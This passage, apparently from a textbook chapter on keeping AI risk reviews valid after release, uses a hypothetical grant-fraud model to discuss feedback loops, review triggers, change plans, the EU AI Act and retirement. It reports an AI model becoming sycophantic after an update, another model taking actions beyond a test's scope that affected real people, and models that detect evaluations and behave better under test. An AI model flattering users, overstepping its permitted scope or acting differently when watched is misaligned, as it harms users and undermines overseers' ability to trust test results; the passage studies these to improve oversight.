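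If the new version divides the checks in proportion to the frauds found, the split is 40 and 60 again. If it gives the group that looks riskier more than a proportional share, the skew grows. In the table, the figure for second-language applicants comes first in each pair.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, in proportion to frauds found | Year 2, with ten more checks on the "riskier" group |
|---|---|---|---|
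| Checks | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 | 50 and 50 |
| Frauds found | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| Fraud rate in the records | 2.0% and 0.75% | 2.0% and 0.75% | 2.5% and 0.63% |
| Honest people checked | 36 of 180 (20%) and 54 of 720 (7.5%) | 36 of 180 (20%) and 54 of 720 (7.5%) | 45 of 180 (25%) and 45 of 720 (6.25%) |
| Frauds found per 100 checks | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The usual measure of success, frauds found per 100 checks, is 10 every time. It would also be 10 with a fair split, so the extra checks on second-language applicants don't help the agency find more fraud. Yet the records seem to justify them each year. These figures are averages. In a real year, the original 40 and 60 checks might by chance turn up five frauds in each group, and the next version would treat that accident as a pattern.

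The error comes from dividing the number of frauds found by the number of applications instead of the number of checks. Per check, the rate is 10% in both groups. That correction works here because staff chose which applications to check at random within each group. The real grant model picks the applications that look most suspicious, and these may differ from the rest. The agency therefore also needs outcomes for some applications the model did not pick.

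Correcting the data once is not enough. The data manager corrected the old records before the model gate, but next year's records will come from the reworked model's picks. The register entry for unequal wrong flags would also be out of date, because it lists past checks by staff as a cause, and by then the model's picks would determine whom staff check.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An organisation that buys part of its system may not know when that part changes. Suppose the grant agency uses a supplier's language model to translate documents before its own model scores them. A new version of the translator translates a common phrase as "undeclared work" instead of "casual work". People who used the phrase begin to look suspicious, even though the agency's own model has not changed since its panel approved it.

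Even the supplier may not understand what it has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

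OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each, developers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them and evaluated the result. The April update included changes to the use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so rewarding a thumbs-up can teach a model to agree. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

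The combined model then went through the normal review. It generally did well on the company's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the good results and launched it.

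The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the fault reached a very large number of people in only a few days.

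The release review had plenty of evidence but no criterion for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's own published principles discouraged it. The trial with users could not make up for this, because they approved of the model partly because it was sycophantic. The testers' unease was the best evidence available, but it had no formal weight in the decision.

OpenAI promised several changes to its review:

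- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement.
- Release tests include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and some updates first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The last promise matters most to other organisations. OpenAI had expected the April update to be minor and didn't announce it proactively. If an organisation's staff used ChatGPT that weekend, they were using a model their organisation hadn't reviewed. OpenAI's account is candid, but it comes from the company whose process failed, and it includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is at least consistent with the first promise.

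### New uses and new powers

OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a main focus of its safety work. This shift in use could raise the system's risks without any change to its code, because an agreeable tone that does little harm in a discussion of holiday plans can be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking medication.

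At the grant agency, the housing office might ask for the list of 4,000 flagged applicants to avoid unreliable tenants. The test results would all still be correct, so a review that checked only the model's performance would find no fault. But 3,520 of the people on the list (88%) are honest, and they could now lose a home, whereas the original review considered only a late payment. The review's stated purpose would be false, and its account of who is affected would be too, since nobody consulted housing applicants or their families.

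An agent's new powers can have the same effect. Suppose an AI assistant at the agency drafts letters, and a member of staff reads each one before it goes out. A wrong refusal in a draft takes the reader a minute to correct. If the agency then lets the assistant send letters itself, it may make exactly as many mistakes as before, but wrong refusals now reach applicants, so the likelihood of a mistake stays the same while its impact rises. If the assistant also gains a memory of past cases, it could put one applicant's details into another's letter. The risk register has no entry for this because it could not happen before. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

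Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how a single permission changed who was at risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave the model internet access, as was their standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off for the test, so this share is weak evidence about ordinary use. But any list of the people a simulation could affect would have been short, and internet access made that list incomplete. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard.

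### When nothing has changed except the setting

Test evidence may not carry over to real use even if the model, its users and the world stay the same. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, attributes this to three weaknesses in traditional tests of large language models: they cover too few situations, the situations are unlike real use, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

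Models now commonly infer that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. A model can consider this and still act as it would anywhere else, so the figure alone doesn't show that the test results were wrong.

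Evidence on the effect is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them substantially if it was wrong.

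A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that tests can also make a model look better than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

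The two results may be compatible. A line about measuring behaviour nearly tells the model what the test is for, which is the information that mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's study. A gatekeeper should therefore ask both whether the model noticed the test and what it probably thought the test was measuring. Developers don't always publish enough to answer these questions. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

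OpenAI's alternative is to take real conversations from a recent release, remove identifying details and have the new model continue them. These tests are more realistic, but the conversations come from past use, so they may contain few examples of newly discovered uses.

The grant model only ranks forms and can't detect that it is being tested, but the staff who use it can. During the pilot, they know that a second person reads every refusal before the letter goes out, so they may question applicants more fairly than they will a year later, with a backlog and no second reader. A low rate of wrong refusals in the pilot would therefore be evidence about the model and the second reader together.

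### How deep the misfit goes

Project methods assume that the work has a defined end, that the product is fixed by launch and that uncertainty shrinks along the way. The argument against using them for AI is that all three assumptions fail, though to different extents.

When a project to build an AI system ends, its budget closes, the team moves to other work and a manager takes over running the system. But the review has no natural end, because most of the harm it is meant to prevent can only occur after launch. In its risk toolkit, the UK Government tells departments that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against, and that they need to manage its risks until they retire it. An organisation that ends the review with the project loses the people who know why the system's limits were set where they were.

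The second assumption often holds for months at a time. Most deployed models stay frozen between releases, so each release is an obvious point for review. This works less well when releases are frequent. GPT-4o received a major update about every ten weeks, while a peer review under Canada's rules typically takes one to three months, so outside reviewers could finish their report on a version that users no longer have. Even while a model is frozen and treats the same input the same way, its error rates can change, as the hospital studies found.

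Burdakov and Ahn noted that uncertainty may grow during a project. After launch, more data can even make an estimate worse. Suppose the grant agency combines the year it tested at the gate, when the ratio of wrong-flag rates was 1.15, with the year after the new form, when it was 1.59. The combined ratio is 1.36, with a 95% interval of about 1.29 to 1.43. The agency would be more confident in this estimate because the interval is narrower than the one for the first year alone, but the interval contains neither year's true figure.

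Defenders of ordinary project methods can reply that these problems are not unique to AI. A payroll program also goes wrong when tax law changes, software suppliers regularly release updates, and people use spreadsheets for purposes their makers did not foresee. The UK Government's toolkit notes that managing AI risk shares principles with good software practice, and it advises teams to build on their existing governance.

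Some models last well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, tested models on patients from 2018. A model trained only on 2008 records still predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 records. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, a model that predicts deaths after surgery did only modestly worse on new patients than in its original tests. Both results concern AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so they show that the rankings lasted but not whether the predicted risks stayed accurate. In Kopanitsa's first six months, calibration slipped while AUROC barely changed.

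The misfit is one of degree, as the defenders say, but the degree varies a great deal between systems. One reason is that some failures are easier to notice. An employee can find a payroll error by comparing two payslips, but an honest applicant whose money is late can't see that people like them wait more often than others, and each check looks reasonable to the person who makes it. Another reason is that developers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular change, whereas OpenAI found nothing wrong with the parts of its April update when it tested them separately.

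Staged review therefore works best for a frozen model when the organisation soon learns the outcome of every case. It works much less well for a model that learns from its own choices, and worst for an agent whose permissions keep growing, because the approval may describe a system that existed for only a few weeks. If the grant agency leaves its model unchanged, its situation is closer to that of the hospitals than to that of ChatGPT. But the agency can't see its mistakes among the applications it never checks, and once it starts to retrain the model, last year's "go" decision is no longer evidence about the model in use.

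## Keeping the review valid after release

The grant agency's panel can't meet every time something changes, but its approval soon loses value if nobody looks at the system again. The agency can use four methods to keep the approval valid: reviews on fixed dates, triggers that reopen the review, a plan that approves some changes in advance, and gradual releases that staff can reverse.

### Reviews on fixed dates

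The simplest method is to set the next review date at the release gate. Before that review, the manager responsible for the system lists everything that has changed since the previous one, including versions, inputs, users and complaints. The panel checks the stated purpose, the limits and the list of people affected against current evidence, then chooses among the same four outcomes as at any other gate.

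The approval should expire on the scheduled review date unless the panel renews it. Otherwise, the model stays in use whenever a busy panel postpones the meeting. Six months after release is a sensible first review date, because two of the four hospital systems in Kopanitsa's study were already giving unreliable risk estimates by then. After that, a yearly review may be enough for a frozen model.

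When reviews happen only on scheduled dates, problems that arise between them go undetected until the next review. The new application form makes the model delay 216 more honest second-language applicants a year. If the agency introduced the form a month after an annual review, about 198 of those delays would happen before the panel met again.

### Review triggers

A review trigger is an event or measured value, fixed in advance, that reopens the review. Events give the earliest warning, because someone at the agency knows about a new form weeks before the first applicant fills it in. Measurements can reveal problems that nobody expected. The grant agency might use the following list.

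| Trigger | Who watches for it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The agency plans to change the application form or the way staff record answers | Forms manager | The data manager tests the model on sample forms before the change |
| The wrong-flag rate for second-language applicants exceeds 13.5% in a month or 11.3% in a quarter | Data manager | The head of payments investigates within two working days |
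| The ratio of wrong-flag rates exceeds 1.25 over 12 months | Data manager | The head of payments suspends the model, and the panel meets |
| The translation tool gives new output for a fixed set of old documents | An automatic nightly test | The data manager stops using the tool and contacts the supplier |
| Another office asks for the fraud scores | Whoever receives the request | The panel decides before anyone shares them |
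| An applicant reports serious harm, such as an eviction notice | Complaints team | The head of payments responds the same day |

Each trigger also needs a default action in case nobody responds. The agency could stop using the model after two working days without a response and pick applications at random until someone has investigated. Random selection would let through about eight more frauds a week, so the head of payments would have a good reason to respond.

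A list of triggers covers only the problems that people foresaw when they wrote it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and it probably would not have listed sycophancy as a trigger either. The agency can partly make up for this by letting any employee or advice charity request a review, and by requiring the panel to reply in writing.

Reports of harm are not enough on their own. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, points out that the US database of harmful events involving medical devices can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. The grant agency would have the same problem if it relied on complaints, since each delayed applicant sees only their own delay.

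### How much data a trigger needs

The thresholds in the table depend on how much a measured rate varies by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If the true wrong-flag rate is 10%, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of honest applicants. About 653 honest second-language applicants arrive each month. The last column of the next table gives the chance that the measured rate would exceed the normal range if the true rate rose to 12%.

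| Period | Honest second-language applicants | Standard error | Normal range at a true rate of 10% (95%) | Chance of detecting a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 653 | 1.2 points | 7.7–12.3% | 41% |
| Quarter | 1,960 | 0.7 points | 8.7–11.3% | 82% |
| Year | 7,840 | 0.3 points | 9.3–10.7% | Over 99% |

A rate of 12% in one month is within the normal range, so the data manager can't distinguish it from chance variation. The same rate over a quarter is almost three standard errors above 10%, which would rarely happen by chance.

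The agency should set a high threshold for the monthly rate, to catch sudden failures, and a lower one for the quarterly rate. A monthly threshold of 13.5% is three standard errors above 10%, so a false alarm would be very rare. A quarterly threshold of 11.3% would give a false alarm roughly once in ten years. A monthly threshold of 11% would be too low. Even if nothing had changed, the measured rate would exceed it about one month in five, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

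If the rate rises to 12%, about 39 more honest people have their payments delayed during the three months it takes to collect a quarter's data. The new form raised the rate to 12.8%, which would set off the quarterly trigger about 97% of the time but the monthly one only about 30% of the time. The trigger for planned changes to the form could have prevented the extra payment delays altogether.

Estimating the ratio between the two groups takes even more data. If the true ratio is 1.15, chance alone would push the measured ratio above 1.25 in about one of every eight quarters, so the trigger uses 12 months of data. A smaller organisation may never have enough cases for a useful statistical trigger, so it should rely more on events and on reading individual cases.

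### Random checks of the other applications

The agency can monitor wrong flags fairly well without knowing which unflagged applicants are honest, because staff find out which flagged applicants are honest and almost all the others are honest too. Even if second-language applicants committed all 320 frauds that the model missed, counting them as honest would change the measured rate of wrong flags only from 10.0% to 9.6%.

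Missed fraud is much harder to monitor. If the model didn't detect a new type of fraud, the agency could go on finding 480 frauds a year while the number it missed doubled. To notice this, staff need to check a random sample of the applications that the model did not flag.

If the agency uses 400 of its 4,000 checks for a random sample, the model picks 3,600 applications and staff draw the sample from the other 36,400. They would find about four frauds in it. Each sampled application represents 91 of the 36,400, so the model would have missed an estimated total of about 364 frauds, with a 95% interval of about 100 to 930. Three years of similar results would narrow the interval to about 190 to 640.

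With the random checks, the agency would detect up to about 44 fewer frauds a year, and up to 44 more honest people would wait. But the agency would get evidence from cases selected independently of the model. The data manager can also use this evidence for retraining, if each random case is given the weight of the 91 applications it represents. Otherwise the new model would learn mainly from cases selected using the old model.

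### Predetermined change plans

A predetermined change plan, approved in advance, describes how a system may change without a new approval. The best-known scheme is for medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

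A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts, and the grant agency could use the same structure.

| Part | Contents | The grant agency's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the developer intends to make | Retrain the model once a year on recent applications, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Modification protocol | How the developer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks | Include the random checks, and test on applications the developers have not seen. Release only if the ratio is at most 1.25, the second-language wrong-flag rate is at most 11%, and the model finds at least 450 frauds |
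| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | The new model may learn from its predecessor's picks, and the random checks reduce this risk |

If a retrained model passes, the data manager can release it without a panel meeting. If it fails, the old model stays in use while the team investigates. The authorisation is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning", as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* puts it, and it does not cover new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The agency would need a new approval to add the time an applicant takes to fill in the form as an input.

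*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people, respectively, that it classifies correctly). The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any subgroup they tested.

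Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the 43 plans included all the elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

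The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. Timing may partly explain it, since the final guidance appeared only in the last weeks of the second year they studied. Manufacturers also generally lock their devices after authorisation, and those that expect no changes have little use for a plan.

A change plan's main weakness is that it covers only changes the developer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which examines a proposal to introduce these plans in EU device law, notes that developers of innovative AI often can't predict their changes when they apply. A developer may respond by writing a vague plan that permits almost anything. A panel can guard against this by asking for an example of a change the plan would not allow, and by refusing any change that has no pass mark.

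The public should be able to see what the panel has permitted. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. The grant agency could publish its whole plan, except details that would help people commit fraud.

### Staged rollout with a tested way back

Even a change that passes its tests may fail in use, so the agency should begin with a small share of applications. The steps are:

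1. Staff practise the return to the old procedure and time it.
2. The new version handles a random tenth of applications for a month, while the old version handles the rest.
3. The data manager compares the two groups, and staff read every complaint about the new version.
4. If the new version stays within its limits, its share rises to half and then to all.
5. The old version stays ready for use until the next scheduled review.

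Random allocation matters because one local office might have hardly any second-language applicants. It also exposes both groups to outside changes, so the data manager is less likely to attribute the effects of those changes to the new version.

The first stage can reveal only large failures. A tenth of one month's applications would include about 65 honest second-language applicants, and the standard error at a 10% wrong-flag rate would be 3.7 points. The agency would have about a 70% chance of noticing if the rate doubled to 20%. To detect a rise to 12% as reliably as it can with a full quarter's data, it would have to stay at this stage for 30 months. A successful first month therefore shows little about small differences in fairness, but if the rate doubled, about seven extra people would wait that month, compared with about 65 if all applications were included.

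Switching back to the old version may also fail. The old version may not be able to read data from the new form, or the person who knew how to restart it may have left. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, and a small agency that had never practised switching back could take much longer.

Going back to an earlier version doesn't always help. After the form changed, for example, last month's model would have been no better, because the change had made that model unfair. The agency therefore needs a second fallback that doesn't depend on any model, such as a random draw. Switching versions also doesn't release payments that the faulty one has already delayed, so someone has to find those applicants and pay them.

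### How the EU AI Act treats change

The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it into use. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For most uses listed in Annex III, including the grant agency's, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a substantial modification is a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If an organisation makes such a change to a high-risk system it bought, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

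Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release from a new assessment. The provider must have determined the changes at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That seems to fit a model that updates itself better than one that staff retrain once a year. But yearly retraining could still avoid a new assessment under the definition of "substantial modification" if the provider had planned for it.

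The law leaves a good deal of room for argument, as a few changes at the grant agency show.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A new application form, with the same model | Probably not by itself, because the AI system has not changed |
| Yearly retraining within a plan from the first assessment | Probably not |
| An unplanned new input that makes wrong flags less equal | Probably yes, if it affects compliance |
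| Staff use a setting to raise the number of checks from 4,000 to 6,000 | Unclear; the code is the same, but more people wait |
| A supplier replaces the language model in the translation tool | Unclear; it depends on the effect and on what the first assessment anticipated |
| The agency adapts the scores for choosing housing tenants | Probably yes, because the purpose changes |

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. Schnurr observes that this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broader first assessment reduces the need for later ones. Schnurr also warns against interpreting the definition so broadly that providers stop improving their systems, and suggests that guidance could list changes that do and do not count. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a new assessment need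 not repeat every test, because a manufacturer can reuse evidence about aspects that the change doesn't affect.

Two other duties apply even without a substantial modification. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs, and to address any loops that remain. The grant agency's random checks are one way to weaken such a loop. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

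The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires providers to monitor a system after release. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. They must also write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, include interactions with other AI systems. For the grant agency, Article 72 is the best protection against a change of form, because the monitoring duty applies even if the model doesn't change.

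Monitoring each system separately can miss problems caused by how systems interact. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds afterwards. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate. The second system, though unchanged, then receives estimates unlike those in its tests and may give worse warnings. Patients could therefore receive worse care even if each system passes its own review.

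The European Commission has been slow to issue guidance. *Article 96* requires it to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which Schnurr described in June 2026 as still to come. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Its guidance on monitoring, with a template for the monitoring plan, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III uses apply.

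The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026) introduces a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Deployers must keep their answers up to date, so the grant agency would need to revise its entry on specific harms when the wrong-flag rates changed, even if the law did not require a new conformity assessment.

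### When small changes add up

A system can drift far from the one the panel approved even if every update complies with the change plan. Suppose the agency retrains its model every quarter, and the plan allows each version to raise the wrong-flag rate for second-language applicants by up to half a percentage point over the previous version.

| Version | Wrong-flag rate | Change from previous version | Change from first approved version |
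|---|---|---|---|
| First approved | 10.0% | | |
| After two updates | 11.0% | +0.5 points | +1.0 point |
| After four updates | 12.0% | +0.5 points | +2.0 points |
| After eight updates | 14.0% | +0.5 points | +4.0 points |

After two years of updates that each complied with the rule, the model would delay about 314 more honest second-language applicants a year than the version the panel approved.

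The agency can prevent this by comparing every new version with the first approved one. It keeps a working copy of the original, runs it alongside the new version on the same recent applications, and hides the original's scores from staff. Because both versions score the same people, the comparison is less noisy than one between different years. Fibresolve's plan partly did this, with overall targets based on the original device. But subgroup results were compared with the prior version, so small losses for a subgroup could accumulate over successive updates.

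The original model's performance can also get worse, which makes it an imperfect standard for judging new versions. On the new form, it wrongly flags 12.8% of honest second-language applicants, so a new version that wrongly flagged 12.5% would look like an improvement even though it exceeded the plan's limit of 11%. The panel therefore needs the fixed limits from the original approval as well as the original model.

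Some changes don't show up in error rates. Over two years, the agency might add three inputs, give a second office access and let an assistant send letters. Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, although this would add to providers' work. The agency could do this at each scheduled review by listing every change since the first approval on one page and asking whether the panel would approve the whole system today.

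### A supplier that changes its model

The AI Act gives buyers only limited help with notice. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. But the Act is "largely silent", Schnurr finds, on how companies should tell each other about modifications. The agency therefore has to put its demands in the contract:

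- The supplier gives each version a fixed name and does not change a version without renaming it.
- It writes to a named person at the agency at least 60 days before a change, and explains what is different and why.
- The agency can test the new version before it switches, and can keep the old one for at least six months.
- The supplier doesn't use the agency's live cases to compare experimental versions.
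- It reports serious faults within a day, including faults in components it buys from others.

A direct message is required because a busy data manager could easily miss a revised instruction manual. Eglovitch reports that among the US medical devices whose change plans covered notification, 70% used changes to labels or instructions, but only 30% used direct correspondence. The ban on experiments matters because suppliers often give a random share of users a new version, so two applicants could get translations from different models on the same day.

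The agency should also check for changes itself. Each night it can run the same 200 old documents through the translation tool and compare the results with the previous night's. Some language models vary their wording even when nothing has changed, so the agency should check whether the applicants' fraud scores change. This test would have caught the switch from "casual work" to "undeclared work" if the original phrase was in the documents, which is a reason to include common phrases from each language.

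A large supplier may refuse these terms to a small customer. The agency could then run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the model would change only when staff replaced it, but the agency would have to maintain the model and fix its security problems. If it can't run its own model, it should not use that supplier's tool in decisions about people.

### Keeping the register and stakeholder list current

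The risk register needs an update whenever a trigger goes off, a version changes or a complaint reveals a new kind of harm. The agency can show which entries are out of date by giving every piece of evidence an expiry date. For example, if the last test of the wrong-flag rates is more than a year old, the entry's residual risk becomes "unknown", and the panel treats it as high until someone repeats the test, so the owner has to keep testing to keep the score down.

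The stakeholder list becomes outdated for different reasons, which performance data may not reveal. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage method for evaluating AI in real use that ends in continuous monitoring from the viewpoint of people outside the technical team. The monitoring plan must cover whether safeguards still work as intended, who should help identify major changes in the setting, and what resources the monitoring needs.

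For the grant agency, advice charities are well placed to notice such shifts. Suppose applications from second-language speakers fall from 8,000 to 7,200 in the year after launch. The wrong-flag rate could stay at 10%, because people who never apply can't be flagged. The 800 missing applicants might have moved away or found work, or they might have heard about the checks and given up. A charity that talks to them could find out which, and the agency could then consult "people too worried to apply", a group that had been only a guess on its list.

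The agency should go through the list with at least two of these charities every six months, and whenever the system gets a new use or a new group of users. It should also tell the people it consulted before launch about any changes since. Someone who accepted the model because staff read every letter might object once an assistant sends the letters.

### Who owns the review after the project ends

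When the project closes, its board disbands and the data manager may move to another project, so a trigger could go off with nobody responsible for responding. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses a similar problem for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code divides the management of large-scale risks into four responsibilities. It doesn't apply to the grant agency, but the agency can still use the same division.

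| Responsibility | At the grant agency |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A standing panel takes over the project board's power to stop the model |
| Risk ownership | The head of payments manages the risks from day to day |
| Support and monitoring | The data manager measures the rates, runs the tests and keeps the register |
| Assurance | An internal auditor checks the work of the other three and reports to the chief executive |

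The head of payments uses the model every day and can act quickly, but may also have a target for catching fraud. The panel therefore needs the power to suspend the model without the head of payments' agreement. In a small organisation, one person may have to do two of these jobs, but the auditor's job should stay separate.

The code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is easy to forget at the end of a project, when the budget ends. The agency needs to pay for the 400 random checks, storing the original model and perhaps a day a week of the data manager's time. If it can't afford these, the panel should know before it approves the release.

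A good handover takes place while the project team is still there. The team explains the reason for each limit, and the new owners respond to a practice alarm without help. The project closes only when every trigger has a person assigned to watch it and a deputy, both in permanent posts. If any of these people leaves, that should be a trigger too, because a new head of payments, for example, may not know that the model has an expiry date.

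### Retirement

The agency should decide at the release gate what would end the model's use. Reasons could include two failed retrainings in a row, a supplier withdrawing a component, or the loss of the last person who can maintain the system. A simpler method might also become good enough to replace the model. Deciding early is easier because nobody depends on the model yet.

Switching the model off still takes some work. If each check takes ten working days, about 160 applicants are waiting at any time, and staff need to decide whether to finish those checks or pay the applicants at once. They also need a new way to choose which applications to check. If they use a random draw, the agency should warn its finance director that it will find far fewer frauds.

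The agency then has to find every copy of the scores, including any in other offices' files. It should delete the scores it no longer needs, but keep the records for individual cases until the time limit for appeals has passed. An applicant who challenges a refusal next year will need to know which version of the model picked the application and what the staff member saw. The supplier should confirm in writing that it has deleted the agency's data.

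The cases the old model selected could also bias a successor trained on them. The data manager should mark these cases in the archive and keep the random checks separate, so that the next team can tell them apart. Review of the successor starts again at the problem gate, where the panel can ask whether the agency still needs a model.

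## Judging whether the process worked

An auditor, a funder or the next project's team may have to use a completed review's assessments, minutes and test results to judge whether it did any good. They need to ask separately whether the reviewed team followed the procedure, whether doing so changed the project, and whether the changes helped anyone, because the answer to one question can be yes when the answer to the next is no.

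| Question | Evidence that could answer it | The grant agency's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did people follow the procedure? | Dated assessments, minutes, and the limits in force at each gate | The process log and five gate decisions |
| Did the review change the project? | The plans from before and after each gate, and the reason for each difference | The draft model's ratio of 2.0, the "recycle" decision and the reworked model's ratio of 1.15 |
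| Were people better off? | Delays, refusals, appeals and harm after release, against a comparison | The first year's delays for each group |

To answer the second question, an auditor has to estimate what the team would have done without the review. The data manager might have found the error in the records of translated documents anyway. But applicants raised it first, in a consultation the review required, so the review probably deserves the credit.

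The answer to the third question depends on what the reworked model is compared with. The table shows how many more or fewer honest people it delays each year than each of three alternatives.

| Compared with | Second-language applicants | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft model | −392 | +392 | 0 |
| A random draw | 0 | −400 | −400 |
| The staff's own choices before the model | Not yet counted | Not yet counted | Not yet counted |

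The last row matters most to applicants because it compares the model with what they had before. The agency can fill it in only if it kept records of whom staff used to check.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead. Suppose the average check took 15 working days before the review and takes 9 a year later. If checks in another of the agency's grant schemes, which has no model, fell from 12 days to 8 over the same period, something else probably accounts for about four of the six days, and the review might account for the other two.

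Most frameworks call mainly for evidence on the first question. An agency can complete all six items in Article 27 of the EU AI Act before the system has affected anyone. These documents are ready by launch, and an outsider can check them in a few days. Evidence of how the system affects people's lives comes months later, after the project's budget has closed, and it may embarrass the managers who would have to pay to collect it.

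### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model meant to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. Caseworkers made that decision by hand. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center also published the main article, as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

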